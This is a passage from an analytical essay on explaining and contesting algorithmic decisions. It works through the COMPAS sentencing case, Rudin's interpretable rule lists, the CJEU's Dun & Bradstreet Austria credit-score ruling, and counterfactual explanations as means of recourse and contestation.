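Loomis also objected that COMPAS took his sex into account, but he and the state disagreed about how. He believed that it counted being male as a risk factor, which would have raised his score. The state believed that it scored everyone in the same way and then compared men with men and women with women. That comparison could have lowered his score, since men reoffend more often and the same record would therefore indicate less risk relative to other men.

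### Why the court allowed the score

Loomis's lawyer, Rosenberg (2016), argued that the secrecy violated due process because it kept defendants from challenging the assessment's scientific validity. Wisconsin defendants have a right to be sentenced on accurate information and to verify the report the judge uses. In an earlier case, the US Supreme Court had ruled that a judge denied a defendant due process by imposing a death sentence based partly on information the defence had never seen.

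The Wisconsin court thought Loomis's position was different because he had access to the whole report and could correct the answers or argue that other facts showed the scores to be wrong. But while he could have corrected an answer by showing that he had 11 arrests instead of 12, he could not have shown a mistake in the formula, such as COMPAS giving arrests too much weight.

A year later, the federal court in Houston decided that teachers should have had a way to verify their secret scores. The scores mattered more in Houston, which had dismissed teachers because of them. Loomis's judge cited the score but also the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, including his failures under supervision. The judge later said the sentence would have been exactly the same without COMPAS.

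The ruling forbids judges to use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. A score also may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely be supervised in the community, and the judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any report containing COMPAS scores must warn the judge that:

- Northpointe has kept the calculation and the weights secret.
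- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS to help corrections departments with treatment, supervision and parole, not to help judges with sentencing.

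These warnings give a judge reason to trust the score less, but no indication of whether it is likely to be too high or too low. Knowing that the weights are secret, for example, doesn't help a judge tell whether an 8 should have been a 6 or a 9.

Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. There is little point in showing a judge the score unless it sometimes changes a sentence. When it does, even in combination with other factors, the defendant has a strong interest in checking it.

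The justices themselves had trouble understanding COMPAS. Justice Shirley Abrahamson reported that they repeatedly asked both sides how it worked and received few answers. Northpointe offered to file a brief about the tool, but the court refused, which Abrahamson considered a mistake.

### Disclosure as the remedy

Northpointe could have shown how COMPAS worked without any new explanation method. Rudin (2018) points out in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that experts designed COMPAS by hand, and that its documentation suggests people could understand it if Northpointe published it. In Müller's terms, its opacity was shallow because the company knew the formula and chose not to share it. The court could have ordered disclosure, or barred the state from using a score at sentencing if defendants are not allowed to see its formula.

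Trying to explain a secret formula from outside can produce false accusations. The news organization ProPublica fitted a simple formula to the COMPAS scores of defendants in Florida. Race still made a difference after ProPublica accounted for age and criminal history, so it accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS probably uses age and criminal history in a more complicated way than ProPublica's formula could represent. Race is correlated with both, so it may have made up for what the simple formula missed.

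ProPublica also found that COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk far more often than white defendants. Northpointe disputes this analysis too, but Rudin's objection does not affect it, because ProPublica compared the scores with what defendants later did, without assuming anything about how COMPAS works.

### Rudin's case against explained black boxes

Disclosing a model would not be enough if it is too complex to follow. Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, developers should build interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. Such an explanation can't match the opaque model perfectly, or it could replace the model. If it matches in 90 percent of cases, a defendant cannot know whether his case is among the other 10 percent.

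Judges also need to combine a risk score with facts the model leaves out. According to Rudin, COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, and many judges may not know this. A judge who assumes the score already covers the crime's seriousness may give that seriousness too little weight, a mistake that would be obvious if the model were published.

Complicated models also give clerks more chances to make mistakes. Rudin puts the number of factors in COMPAS at more than 130. If clerks enter 1 percent of answers wrongly, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in 130 answers is

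1 − 0.99^130 ≈ 73 percent.

With three answers, it is about 3 percent. Not every error would change a score, but a defendant needs to know which answers matter to know which to check.

### A rule list that matches COMPAS

Rudin and her colleagues built a program called CORELS that produces short lists of if-then rules. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) describes how they applied it to 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida, who had received COMPAS scores before trial in 2013 and 2014. The aim was to predict who would face a new criminal charge within two years. A typical list was:

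1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

CORELS chooses the list with the lowest value of

share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules,

and proves that no other list made from the available conditions does better. The researchers set λ to 0.005, so the program adds a rule only if it reduces the error rate by at least half a percentage point, or about 31 of the 6,217 people in each training set. This keeps the list short. When the researchers let the program use race, none of the best lists included it.

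| | COMPAS | Rule list |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 66.0% | 66.5% |
| Information used | More than 130 factors, by Rudin's count | Age, sex, prior offences |
| Can a defendant recalculate the result? | No | Yes |

Neither result is impressive. About 46 percent of the people in the data faced a new charge, so predicting "no new charge" for everyone would have been right about 54 percent of the time. The rule list's error rates also differ between black and white defendants about as much as COMPAS's do, so a readable model is not necessarily fair.

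With 12 arrests, Loomis would almost certainly have fallen under the third rule, so his result would probably have been no better than it was under COMPAS. But his lawyer could have argued that the rule treats a man with four recent offences the same as one whose four offences are decades old. The first rule is harder to defend, since it predicts a new charge for every 19-year-old man, including those who have never been in trouble. COMPAS might contain something equally objectionable, but a defendant could not find out.

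Rudin proposes that the law forbid opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Based on the Florida figures, the stronger rule would exclude COMPAS.

Companies that charge for each prediction have a reason to oppose this, because nobody would keep paying for a model that fits in four lines of text. Rudin suggests paying developers a lump sum and publishing the model. Some worry that people would game a published model, but she says a well-designed one rewards real improvement. This is hardly a concern with the Florida list, because defendants can't change their age or past offences, and they can keep their offence count from rising only by not offending again.

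### When accuracy and interpretability conflict

Rudin calls it a myth that there is necessarily a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Her claim is strongest for data in tables with meaningful columns, such as age or number of arrests. In her work on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms she tried on a fixed set of data differed in performance by at most 1 percent. Interpretable results led to larger gains because they revealed errors in the data that her team could then correct.

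She also explains why simple models should often do well. When data are limited or noisy, many different models fit them about equally well. The larger and more varied this group is, the more likely it is to include a simple model. Criminal records are this kind of data, since they leave out much of what determines whether someone is charged again. Abrahamson cited another study in which a model using only sex, age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests did as well as COMPAS. The argument offers less support for simple models where complex ones clearly predict better, because few simple models can then be among the best.

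Images and language are harder. Rudin describes a neural network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with typical parts from its training images, such as a sparrow's throat. It was about as accurate as the opaque networks it was based on. A person can see which parts the network matched, but it is harder to inspect what it learned to count as similar.

Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, conclude that the type of AI and its purpose determine whether there is a trade-off. They note that a strict requirement for interpretable models could exclude large language models from courts, since these depend on huge neural networks. A court in Rotterdam has tried using such models to help judges write criminal verdicts. A short list of rules could not do that job, so under a strict requirement the court would have to give up this help with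 writing as well as some accuracy.

One of their sources, *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell and colleagues, 2022), measured how well people understood different models in two areas of public policy. It found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, which supports Rudin. But it also found that people understood opaque models about as well as supposedly interpretable ones, and that extra information about a model could confuse them. A judge may therefore not understand even a short formula, though an expert for the defence can at least use it to recalculate the result.

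### Whether judges are any more transparent

Loomis could not inspect his judge's thinking either. Zerilli and colleagues (2019) extend the double standard argument, which London makes about doctors, to officials and courts. People, including judges, are unaware of much of what drives their decisions, and they invent reasons afterwards without noticing. Zerilli and colleagues cite evidence that prejudicial news coverage affects judges and jurors in similar ways, and they note that appeal courts rarely overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible.

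They still think AI decisions need explaining, but only to the standard we apply to people. That means giving reasons suited to practical decisions, such as how much each factor counted or what would have changed the outcome. They see no need to trace every calculation inside a neural network, just as nobody expects judges to describe the activity in their brains.

COMPAS fails even this standard, because Northpointe would not say how much each factor counted. The double standard here favoured the software, since a Wisconsin judge who imposes a sentence without explaining the reasoning behind it makes a legal error. If the judge had rated Loomis 8 out of 10 and refused to say more, an appeal court could have overturned the sentence for that alone.

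Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making* (2022), defend a stricter standard for algorithms than for people in some situations, with driverless cars as an important example. Suppose a driverless car passes a stop sign because it mistook the sign for an advertisement. This would be a good explanation of a human driver's mistake, but engineers who have to repair the car need to know what in its design caused the error, especially if thousands of cars run the same software. A risk score used across a state raises a similar concern, since one badly chosen weight would affect every defendant in the same way, while a single judge's prejudice affects only the people in that judge's court.

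Zerilli and colleagues anticipate this reply and answer that some people also make decisions that affect millions, so the standard should depend on the stakes and not on whether a machine is involved. That is a fair answer about how much transparency to require, but it does not address repair. Engineers can change a faulty weight once they have found it, and there is no equivalent way to correct a judge.

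A judge's written reasons are also useful on appeal, even if they do not truly describe the judge's psychology. The appeal court checks whether the facts in the record support the stated reasons and whether the law permits them. In an earlier Wisconsin case, a father claimed that his sentence punished him for staying at home while his child's mother worked. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin compared the judge's remarks with the record, found that the father was not the child's main carer, and upheld the sentence without having to know what the judge privately thought of stay-at-home fathers.

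A defendant can't challenge a sentence as easily with a post-hoc explanation of a risk score as with a judge's reasons. An appeal court can set a sentence aside because the judge gave a bad reason for it. But if a separate program gives a bad reason for a score, the developer can say that the program misdescribed the model and that the score is still sound. The defendant then has to show what the model really did, which the explanation was supposed to tell him.

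The objection that judges are opaque too is partly right. An appeal court can test the reasons a judge gives, but it will usually miss a prejudice hidden behind acceptable reasons. Finding it may require comparing many sentences, as ProPublica did with risk scores. The Loomis ruling relies on a judge's account of his own reasoning. At sentencing he named the risk tools among his grounds for ruling out probation, but he later said they had made no difference. He may have been right, but a number can influence a person's decision without the person knowing it. The objection also means that rejecting an opaque tool is no improvement if the judge decides less accurately and less fairly without it.

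### What a defendant needs in order to contest judicial AI

Metikoš and van Domselaar ask how specific and faithful an explanation must be for someone to contest a court's use of AI, and how much accuracy a court should give up for it. European law leaves these questions open. Metikoš and van Domselaar read the right to an explanation in the EU's data protection law as covering only fully automated decisions, which excludes most court tools because a judge still decides. The AI Act's right covers tools that assist judges and entitles people to "meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision, but the Act does not define "meaningful".

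On specificity, they find that a general description of a system does little to help someone contest a particular result. ADELE, a pilot system that predicts case outcomes for Italian and Bulgarian judges, provides only a general description. A litigant might use it to argue that the court should not use ADELE at all, but not to show what went wrong in her own case. INACIA, a Brazilian system based on a language model, gives reasons for its assessment of each case, so a litigant could respond to those reasons.

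Whether those reasons must be faithful depends on the purpose of contesting a decision. If the purpose is to correct errors, an unfaithful explanation is nearly useless, because the defendant will attack a factor that made no difference. Metikoš and van Domselaar also consider the view that taking part in one's own trial matters as a form of respect, whatever the result. On that view, a plausible explanation might be enough, since it gives the defendant something to discuss, as a judge's reasons do. But a court could then give an innocent-sounding explanation for a system that profiles people by ethnicity, and the defendant might feel respected and decide not to appeal. Metikoš and van Domselaar conclude that explanations should be faithful as well as specific.

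This may require an interpretable model, even if it is less accurate. They accept that loss of accuracy and suggest, without offering measurements, that a defendant who can contest the system effectively may make the final decision more accurate. Suppose an opaque model is right in 70 percent of cases and an interpretable one in 68 percent. To make up the difference, defendants would have to get 2 of the interpretable model's 32 errors in every 100 cases corrected, or one in sixteen, without also persuading judges to reject correct predictions.

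One in sixteen is harder than it sounds, because most errors of this kind can't be seen at sentencing. A defendant can show that the file lists an arrest that never happened, or that a rule about prior offences makes little sense for offences committed thirty years ago, but he can't show that he will stay out of trouble for the next two years. Contesting errors could easily make up the lost accuracy if they come mainly from wrong records and badly fitting rules, but not if they come mainly from the unpredictability of people's lives. In that case, the argument for the interpretable model would depend more on what the court owes the defendant than on better predictions.

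Metikoš and van Domselaar also stress that many litigants lack the money, time and knowledge to use even a good explanation. A public defender could check the Florida rule list against a client's file in a few minutes. Even if Northpointe had published its whole formula, Loomis might have had to pay an expert to find the mistake in it.

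## A refused phone contract and the right to challenge a credit score

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman a contract that would have cost her €10 a month. It relied on an automated credit assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The woman, whom the court documents call CK, spent years trying to find out how the agency had assessed her. Her case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, which ruled in February 2025.

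The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) recounts the dispute. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. The firm challenged the order in court, claiming that a trade secret protected it from having to say more. It had told CK a score and explained that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 an Austrian federal court found that this was not enough. The decision was final, and the firm told CK nothing new after it. But the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, thought the firm had met its obligations and declined to act, so CK had to go to court again.

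By then there was reason to doubt what CK had first been told, because the score that Dun & Bradstreet showed her indicated very good credit, while the phone company had received an assessment that she was not creditworthy enough for a contract costing €10 a month. The Viennese court handling the case appointed an expert, who listed what CK would need: the data about her, such as her date of birth, address and sex; the mathematical formula; the value she received for each factor; and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. To let her check this information, the expert also wanted a list of the scores that the same formula had produced in the six months before and after hers.

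### What the court said CK was owed

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Lawyers long disagreed about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) argued in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* that the GDPR contained no such legally binding right. The CJEU later ruled that people do have a right to an explanation, so CK may require one of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet actually applied to her data. The court said the right's main purpose is to let people express their view of a decision and contest it.

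CK must be able to understand which of her data Dun & Bradstreet used. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025), adds that she must be able to understand how the firm used them. The court says it could be enough, for example, to tell her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not meet the requirement, because she could not be expected to make sense of either. Dun & Bradstreet also can't excuse itself by saying that its calculations are complicated. If the firm produced one score for CK and another for the phone company, she is entitled to see the second one and to have the difference explained.

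A company that invokes a trade secret must hand the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law generally denied people access if it would reveal a trade secret, and the CJEU found this incompatible with the GDPR. In the Houston teachers' case, the judge let SAS keep its secrets and objected instead to the district's use of the scores. The European approach lets an official examine the secret without making it public, but CK would then depend on that official to notice anything wrong, and Vienna's handling of the 2019 decision is not encouraging.

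The Viennese expert wanted CK to have enough information to verify her score, while the CJEU wanted her to have an explanation she could understand. Most people could do little with a formula, but someone advising CK would need it to recalculate her score. The CJEU ruled only that a formula is not enough by itself, so a court could presumably order a firm to provide both the formula and an explanation.

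In a 2023 judgment about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to give someone a contract (Mondaq, *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*). A firm that only supplies scores can therefore owe people an explanation. The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which was due to apply from November 2026, gives borrowers a right to human intervention and a clear explanation when a lender assesses them automatically. *Explain Yourself* (Evans, Nance and colleagues, 2025) notes that the EU's AI Act also provides a right to an explanation, now in Article 86, and that Britain's version of the GDPR still upholds one. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit. In 2025, federal regulators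 withdrew their guidance on how this requirement applies to complex algorithms, but that did not change the statute.

It is unclear whether existing explanation methods can satisfy such laws. Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024), in *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, examined several fields of European law and found that each requires explanations with different properties. Current methods fell short, especially in describing the model correctly and in estimating how reliable the explanation is. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) ranks methods by how well they fit the AI Act, and notes that the law does not always require a fully personal explanation; one addressed to the "average" customer may be enough. Such an explanation would have been of little use to CK, whose problem was that two assessments of the same person disagreed.

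### How to compute a counterfactual

The CJEU's example of a sufficient explanation closely resembles the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017, such as how much more an applicant would have had to earn to get a loan. They think that such explanations can help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time, and that a bank can provide them without revealing how its model works.

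A good counterfactual should change as little as possible. It is no help to learn that one would have got the loan with ten times the income. The software therefore looks for altered data *x′* that reach the desired score *y′* while staying close to the applicant's real data *x*. It does this by minimizing

λ(*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*),

where *f*(*x′*) is the model's score for the altered data and *d* is the distance between the altered and the real data. The first term is a penalty for missing the desired score, and the second is a penalty for changing the data. The software keeps increasing λ, which makes missing the score more costly, until the altered data come close enough to it.

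For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the changes in all the features after dividing each one by how much that feature typically varies:

*d*(*x*, *x′*) = Σ |*x*ₖ − *x′*ₖ| / MADₖ.

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature *k*. For income, it is the median of the distances between each person's income and the median income. A £3,000 raise therefore counts as a larger change when nearly everyone earns the same than when incomes vary widely. Using this measure also tends to produce short explanations that change only a few features.

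A poor measure of distance can produce nonsensical suggestions. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam results. With a cruder measure of distance, the software suggested changing one student's race to 0.3, although the data recorded race only as 0 or 1. When they restricted race to those two values, the software suggested changing another student's average grade to minus 1.6. Adjusting the distance for how much each feature varies brought the grades back to sensible values.

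The experiment also showed that the network would have predicted better grades for black students if they had been white. A counterfactual that changes race can therefore be evidence of discrimination. But Wachter and colleagues warn against treating a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged as evidence that there was no discrimination, because it describes only some of the factors the decision depends on.

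### Good advice based on a wrong record

Suppose that Ana's bank uses the formula

score = 2 × income − 3 × debt,

with both amounts in thousands of euros, and lends to anyone who scores at least 50. According to its records, Ana earns 28,000 and owes 4,000. Her score is 56 − 12 = 44, so the bank refuses her. She would reach 50 if she earned 3,000 more or owed 2,000 less.

Which of these the bank tells her depends on how much the incomes and debts of other applicants vary:

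| Change | Distance if MAD is 10 for income and 4 for debt | Distance if MAD is 6 for income and 5 for debt |
|---|---|---|
| Earn 3,000 more | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Owe 2,000 less | 0.5 | 0.4 |

In the first case the software recommends a higher income, and in the second it recommends less debt.

Suppose Ana really owes only 1,000 and a clerk typed in the wrong figure. Her score should have been 56 − 3 = 53, and the bank should have given her the loan. If the bank advises her to earn 3,000 more, it is describing its model accurately but giving her no hint of the mistake. She might spend a year looking for a better-paid job to get a loan she already qualified for, with the wrong figure still on file.

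Ana would be much better off hearing that the bank would have approved her if she had owed 2,000. She knows she owes less than that, so she would realize something was wrong. Whether she discovers the error therefore depends on other people's finances.

Wachter and colleagues argue that counterfactuals help people contest decisions based on inaccurate data. A company may hold tens of thousands of items about someone, and the GDPR doesn't oblige it to say which of them affected a decision. A counterfactual can show that person where to look, but only if it includes the item that is wrong. They also recommend giving people several different counterfactuals. This would solve the problem for Ana, because the formula has only two inputs, but it would be less reliable for a score with a hundred.

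Huang and Grote propose a simpler remedy for errors of this kind, which is for the bank to ask applicants to confirm that its records about them are correct. The CJEU likewise treats checking one's data as separate from getting an explanation, and the GDPR gives people a right to check their data. If Ana sees "debt: 4,000", she can tell that the bank has made a mistake without an explanation of the model.

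She does need to know something about the model to find out whether the mistake mattered. If she earned only 26,000, her recorded score would be 40 and her correct score would be 49, so the bank would have refused her anyway.

### Recourse and contestability

Advice to earn more gives Ana recourse, the ability to change her situation to get a better decision next time, but not contestability, the ability to show that the decision already made was wrong and should be revoked. Huang and Grote point out that recourse presupposes that nothing was wrong with the decision. The bank and the applicant can cooperate on recourse because both would like her to qualify. When she contests a decision, their interests may conflict, because the bank could lose its customers' trust or become legally liable if it admits an error.

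Seeking recourse and showing discrimination also tend to require different information, so a single counterfactual will rarely serve both purposes. For recourse, people need to know about things they can change, such as their savings. To show discrimination, they need to know whether the decision depended on things they can't easily change, such as their race or age.

Huang and Grote discuss two accounts of why recourse is valuable in its own right. According to Venkatasubramanian and Alfano, people can plan their lives only if they understand what they must do to reach their goals and don't have to rely on luck. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien argue that recourse gives people real options, provided the recommendations are achievable and varied enough to suit different lives.

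Counterfactuals do not always provide good recourse, though. They describe a change in the data, but not how to bring it about or what else it would affect. Suppose Ana finds a job that pays 3,000 more but has to borrow 4,000 for a car to get there. By the bank's figures, her score would be 62 − 24 = 38, which is worse than before.

She could also improve her score without becoming more likely to repay, for instance by moving a debt into her brother's name. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) describe successful recourse as changing both the decision and the fact it concerns, so that Ana gets the loan and pays it back. Someone who contests a refusal claims instead that she would have paid it back all along.

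How much evidence she needs depends on what she is asking for. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence good enough to trigger a review from evidence good enough to overturn the decision, and they define contestability by the lower standard. Freiesleben and colleagues are interested in the higher standard, so they judge explanation methods more harshly than they would by the lower one.

### Explanations that reveal errors nearby

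Freiesleben and colleagues hold decision-makers to their own standards. A bank wants to lend to people who will repay. Since it can't know who will, it estimates each applicant's chance of repaying and lends if the estimate is above some threshold. This gives an applicant several ways to argue that a mistake has occurred, which they arrange from the strongest to the weakest:

| Level | What is wrong | Evidence that can show it |
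|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The bank refused someone who would have repaid | Relevant facts that the model left out |
| Epistemic contestability | Her true details justified a loan by the bank's own threshold | Errors in her data; disagreement among equally good models |
| Somewhere contestability | The model makes a wrong decision about her or someone similar | Counterfactuals or Anchors, combined with common sense |
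| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model misjudges the chance of repayment for her or someone similar | LIME, combined with common sense |

A decision can be correct at one of the top two levels and wrong at the other. Suppose a bank requires an 80 percent chance of repayment and refuses a man whose chance is 70 percent. If he would have repaid, the refusal was normatively wrong, but it was epistemically correct because the bank followed its rule and judged the risk accurately.

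Only the top two levels give the bank a reason to reverse its decision. According to Freiesleben and colleagues, the usual explanation methods never get an applicant past the third level, even if her common sense is right.

In one of their examples, from a set of German credit data, a model refused an applicant who wanted to borrow 1,344 but would have accepted the same person for 1,382. It makes no sense that asking for 38 more should turn a refusal into an approval. LIME's explanation showed the same oddity, since it gave the size of the loan a positive weight. Anyone in this applicant's position would feel sure the refusal was a mistake.

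But the mistake could be the approval. Suppose the bank lends only to people whose chance of repaying is above 50 percent, and the model refuses someone with a true chance of 20 percent but approves someone very similar whose true chance is 26 percent. Both should have been refused, so the model is wrong about the second applicant. The counterfactual has uncovered a real error, but the first applicant has no claim to a loan.

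LIME provides even weaker evidence. If it shows that a higher income counts against people like the applicant, the model's estimates are probably wrong somewhere in that range, but they may still fall on the right side of the threshold. For example, if the threshold is 50 percent, a model that estimates an 80 percent chance when the true chance is 60 percent still makes the right decision.

Common sense can also be wrong. A bank may treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently because only the 18-year-old can legally take out a loan. A very high income can be a bad sign if it comes from unstable self-employment.

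The argument is less convincing for Anchors, a method that looks for a few conditions that almost guarantee the model's output for similar cases. Suppose Anchors shows that a model refuses nearly everyone who wants a long loan and has a certain type of bank account, although people with enough savings ought to get such loans. The model must then be wrong about some of those with savings. Freiesleben and colleagues say this does not show that the model is wrong about the applicant herself. But if she has enough savings, and savings really are a sufficient reason to lend, that rule alone establishes that the refusal was wrong. The applicant in their counterexample does not meet the rule's conditions. Their argument therefore shows that the Anchor adds little to the rule.

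The German example is also extreme. The paper describes the model as overfitted, meaning it had learned accidental details of its training data, and uses the closest counterfactual among all the applicants the model refused. The model was right in 68 percent of test cases. Since about 70 percent of the people in the data were good credit risks, approving everyone would have done slightly better. An applicant who found this out could not prove that she deserved a loan, but she could fairly ask why the bank was using the model at all. By Huang and Grote's lower standard, the 38 would surely be enough for a review.

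### Evidence that should change the decision

The three kinds of evidence that Freiesleben and colleagues consider strong enough to overturn a decision do not come from standard explanation methods.

**Disagreement among equally good models.** Many models can fit the same data about equally well, which is why Rudin expects a simple one to be among them. These models can still disagree about a particular person, which is called predictive multiplicity. The choice between them may depend on something as arbitrary as the random numbers that developers use to start training. Suppose the bank could have built 100 equally good models, of which 40 would approve Ana and 60 would refuse her. Whatever the right decision is, at least 40 of the models get it wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that the probability that a model built in this way is wrong about her is at least the smaller of the two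 shares, here 40%.

The 40 percent is of limited use to Ana because it describes the bank's way of building models, not whether her refusal was wrong. If the bank was right to refuse her, the 40 models that disagree are wrong. If 90 of the 100 models would approve her and the bank happened to use one of the other 10, the lower bound falls to 10 percent, although her case is much stronger. It would help her more to know what share of the models would have approved her. Even then, disagreement among the models mainly shows that the outcome was partly luck. That is a good reason for a person to review her file, but it doesn't prove that she should get the loan.

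Ana can challenge the score by pointing to **errors in the data**. An employment record may be out of date, or a court judgment may belong to someone else with the same name. If Ana proves that she owes 1,000 and the model approves her with that figure, the bank must either change its decision or admit that it does not trust its own model. This is the strongest of the three challenges because it leaves little to argue about. Ana needs to be able to see her data and to find out what result the model would give for the corrected version, which Freiesleben and colleagues call "what-if" access.

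One way to challenge a score is to present relevant facts that the model left out. A student accused of cheating can show her professor earlier drafts of the essay, and Ana might show the bank a signed contract for a better job. Freiesleben and colleagues appeal to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle that people should base their beliefs on all the available evidence. They also offer a proof that taking more evidence into account never increases the expected number of wrong decisions.

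The proof works only if the bank's threshold is 50 percent. Suppose the threshold is 80 percent and everyone in a group of 100 applicants seems to have an 85 percent chance of repaying. The bank lends to all of them, and 15 default. If it then learns something that splits them into 50 people with a 95 percent chance and 50 with a 75 percent chance, it lends only to the first 50. Two or three of those default, and 37 or 38 of the people it turns away would have repaid, so it makes about 40 wrong decisions instead of 15. The extra evidence isn't good for every applicant, but it is still good for the bank, because a threshold of 80 percent makes sense only if a default costs it four times as much as losing a good customer.

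This is not a reason to stop Ana from presenting evidence in her own favour. But using that evidence is difficult in practice, because the bank has no model for estimating how much a job contract should raise her score, and it knows that applicants will mention only what helps them. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that such cases usually end in negotiation.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already gives people some claim to all three kinds of evidence. People have a right to express their point of view, which could include submitting new facts, and a right to an explanation could include what-if access and information about how uncertain the decision was. The CJEU's ruling gives some support to what-if access, because it mentions telling people how different data would have changed the result. It does not mention training a hundred models to see whether they agree. Freiesleben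 and colleagues concede that their proposals could be costly for lenders and could expose confidential information, but they reply that if a lender can't give people what they need to contest a decision, perhaps it should not automate the decision.

### Letting people question the model

Huang and Grote address the same problem by asking which kinds of failure a counterfactual would reveal. They are most hopeful that it would reveal discrimination. An applicant who learns that the bank would have approved her if she were a man may need no further evidence to demand a review.

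But she has to be given that counterfactual and not another one that is equally true. Sometimes no single change will reveal discrimination. Suppose a model adds 4 points for men and 4 points for white applicants, and a black woman scores 44. Changing only her sex or only her race would bring her to 48, still a refusal, but changing both would bring her to 52, enough to be accepted. To rule out discrimination, someone would have to test every combination of changes. Even if each feature has only one alternative value, there are 3 combinations with two features and 1,023 with ten.

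Counterfactuals are less helpful when a generally accurate model is wrong about an unusual person. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, a vegan whom a model rates as being at high risk of chronic fatigue. He learns that the rating would have been different if he ate meat. The reasoning seems to be that vegans often get too little iron, but Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much. The counterfactual gives him a good argument that the model is wrong about him, but he can see this only if he is told that particular counterfactual and knows about iron, anaemia and his own illness.

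Their solution is to let people choose the counterfactuals themselves. A person could query the model a limited number of times, each time changing whatever she suspects made the difference. This also makes it harder for a lender to choose the explanation that suits it best.

Ana's best first question would be what score the model gives for her true details. She would enter an income of 28,000 and debts of 1,000, get a score of 53, and know that the bank had used different figures. This question would reveal any error that changed the outcome, as long as the error concerned facts she knows. It would not help with an input she doesn't know, such as the rate of unpaid bills in her neighbourhood.

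The number of questions has to be limited because the answers can reveal the model or private information about other people. A formula as simple as the bank's can be worked out from very few answers. Ana knows that an income of 28 and debts of 4 give a score of 44. If she asks about an income of 29, she gets 46, and if she asks about debts of 5, she gets 41. Anyone who guesses that the formula adds up weighted amounts can now write it down. The bank could protect itself by answering only "approved" or "refused", but Ana would then learn less from each question. A large neural network would be much harder to copy this way, so lenders with less transparent models risk less by answering such questions.

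Many people would not know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with an unexplained headache, who knows her own habits but not which of them matter. A good doctor asks her the right questions. Huang and Grote suggest that case workers with legal and statistical knowledge could do the same for people who want to contest a decision, an idea they take from Vredenburgh. They admit that this would be expensive, and they worry that people who learn how a model works will manipulate it, with already privileged people being the best at this. They leave open how much cost is tolerable.

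A case worker could easily cost more than a €10-a-month phone contract is worth. Showing applicants their data and letting them ask a few questions would be much cheaper and would catch the most obvious errors. Expert help is easier to justify when the same score also affects whether someone can get a mortgage.

CK's experience suggests that a tool for asking questions would also have to run the same calculation that led to the refusal, or it would be useless to her. She had already received a good score, but it was not the one the phone company used. She could not check which calculation the tool ran, so a court or the data protection authority would have to.

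### What an explanation is worth if it cannot show a mistake

If the bank's records about Ana are correct, it helps her to know that she needs to earn 3,000 more. Suppose the bank refuses 1,000 people, 50 of them because of errors in their data. Such advice could help many of the other 950, but it could mislead the 50, the only people the bank has wronged, into thinking that they need to change. Average satisfaction with the explanations might still be high, and a bank that measured only satisfaction would not notice the problem.

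Even an explanation that reveals no error can give someone grounds to object, because a lender may treat them unfairly without making any mistake by its own standards. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave such objections aside, but they may be the most important ones in CK's case. The court's expert listed her date of birth, address and sex among the data that might have gone into her score. If people of her age and sex at similar addresses do pay their bills less often, the score may have been as accurate as those data allowed. CK could still object that these facts have nothing to do with how she has handled her own money. To make that argument, she has to know what the score was based on. She also needs the lender to justify using such facts, and no counterfactual can provide that justification.

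The CJEU wants people to receive explanations so that they can contest decisions, but its one example of a sufficient explanation is better suited to recourse. National courts can still make the right effective, because the ruling lets them decide what is sufficient in each case. A court that took that purpose seriously would order Dun & Bradstreet to show CK the data it held about her and the score it gave the phone company, and to tell her what the score would have been if any data she can show to be wrong had been corrected.

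## Explanations that conceal unfairness or discourage challenge

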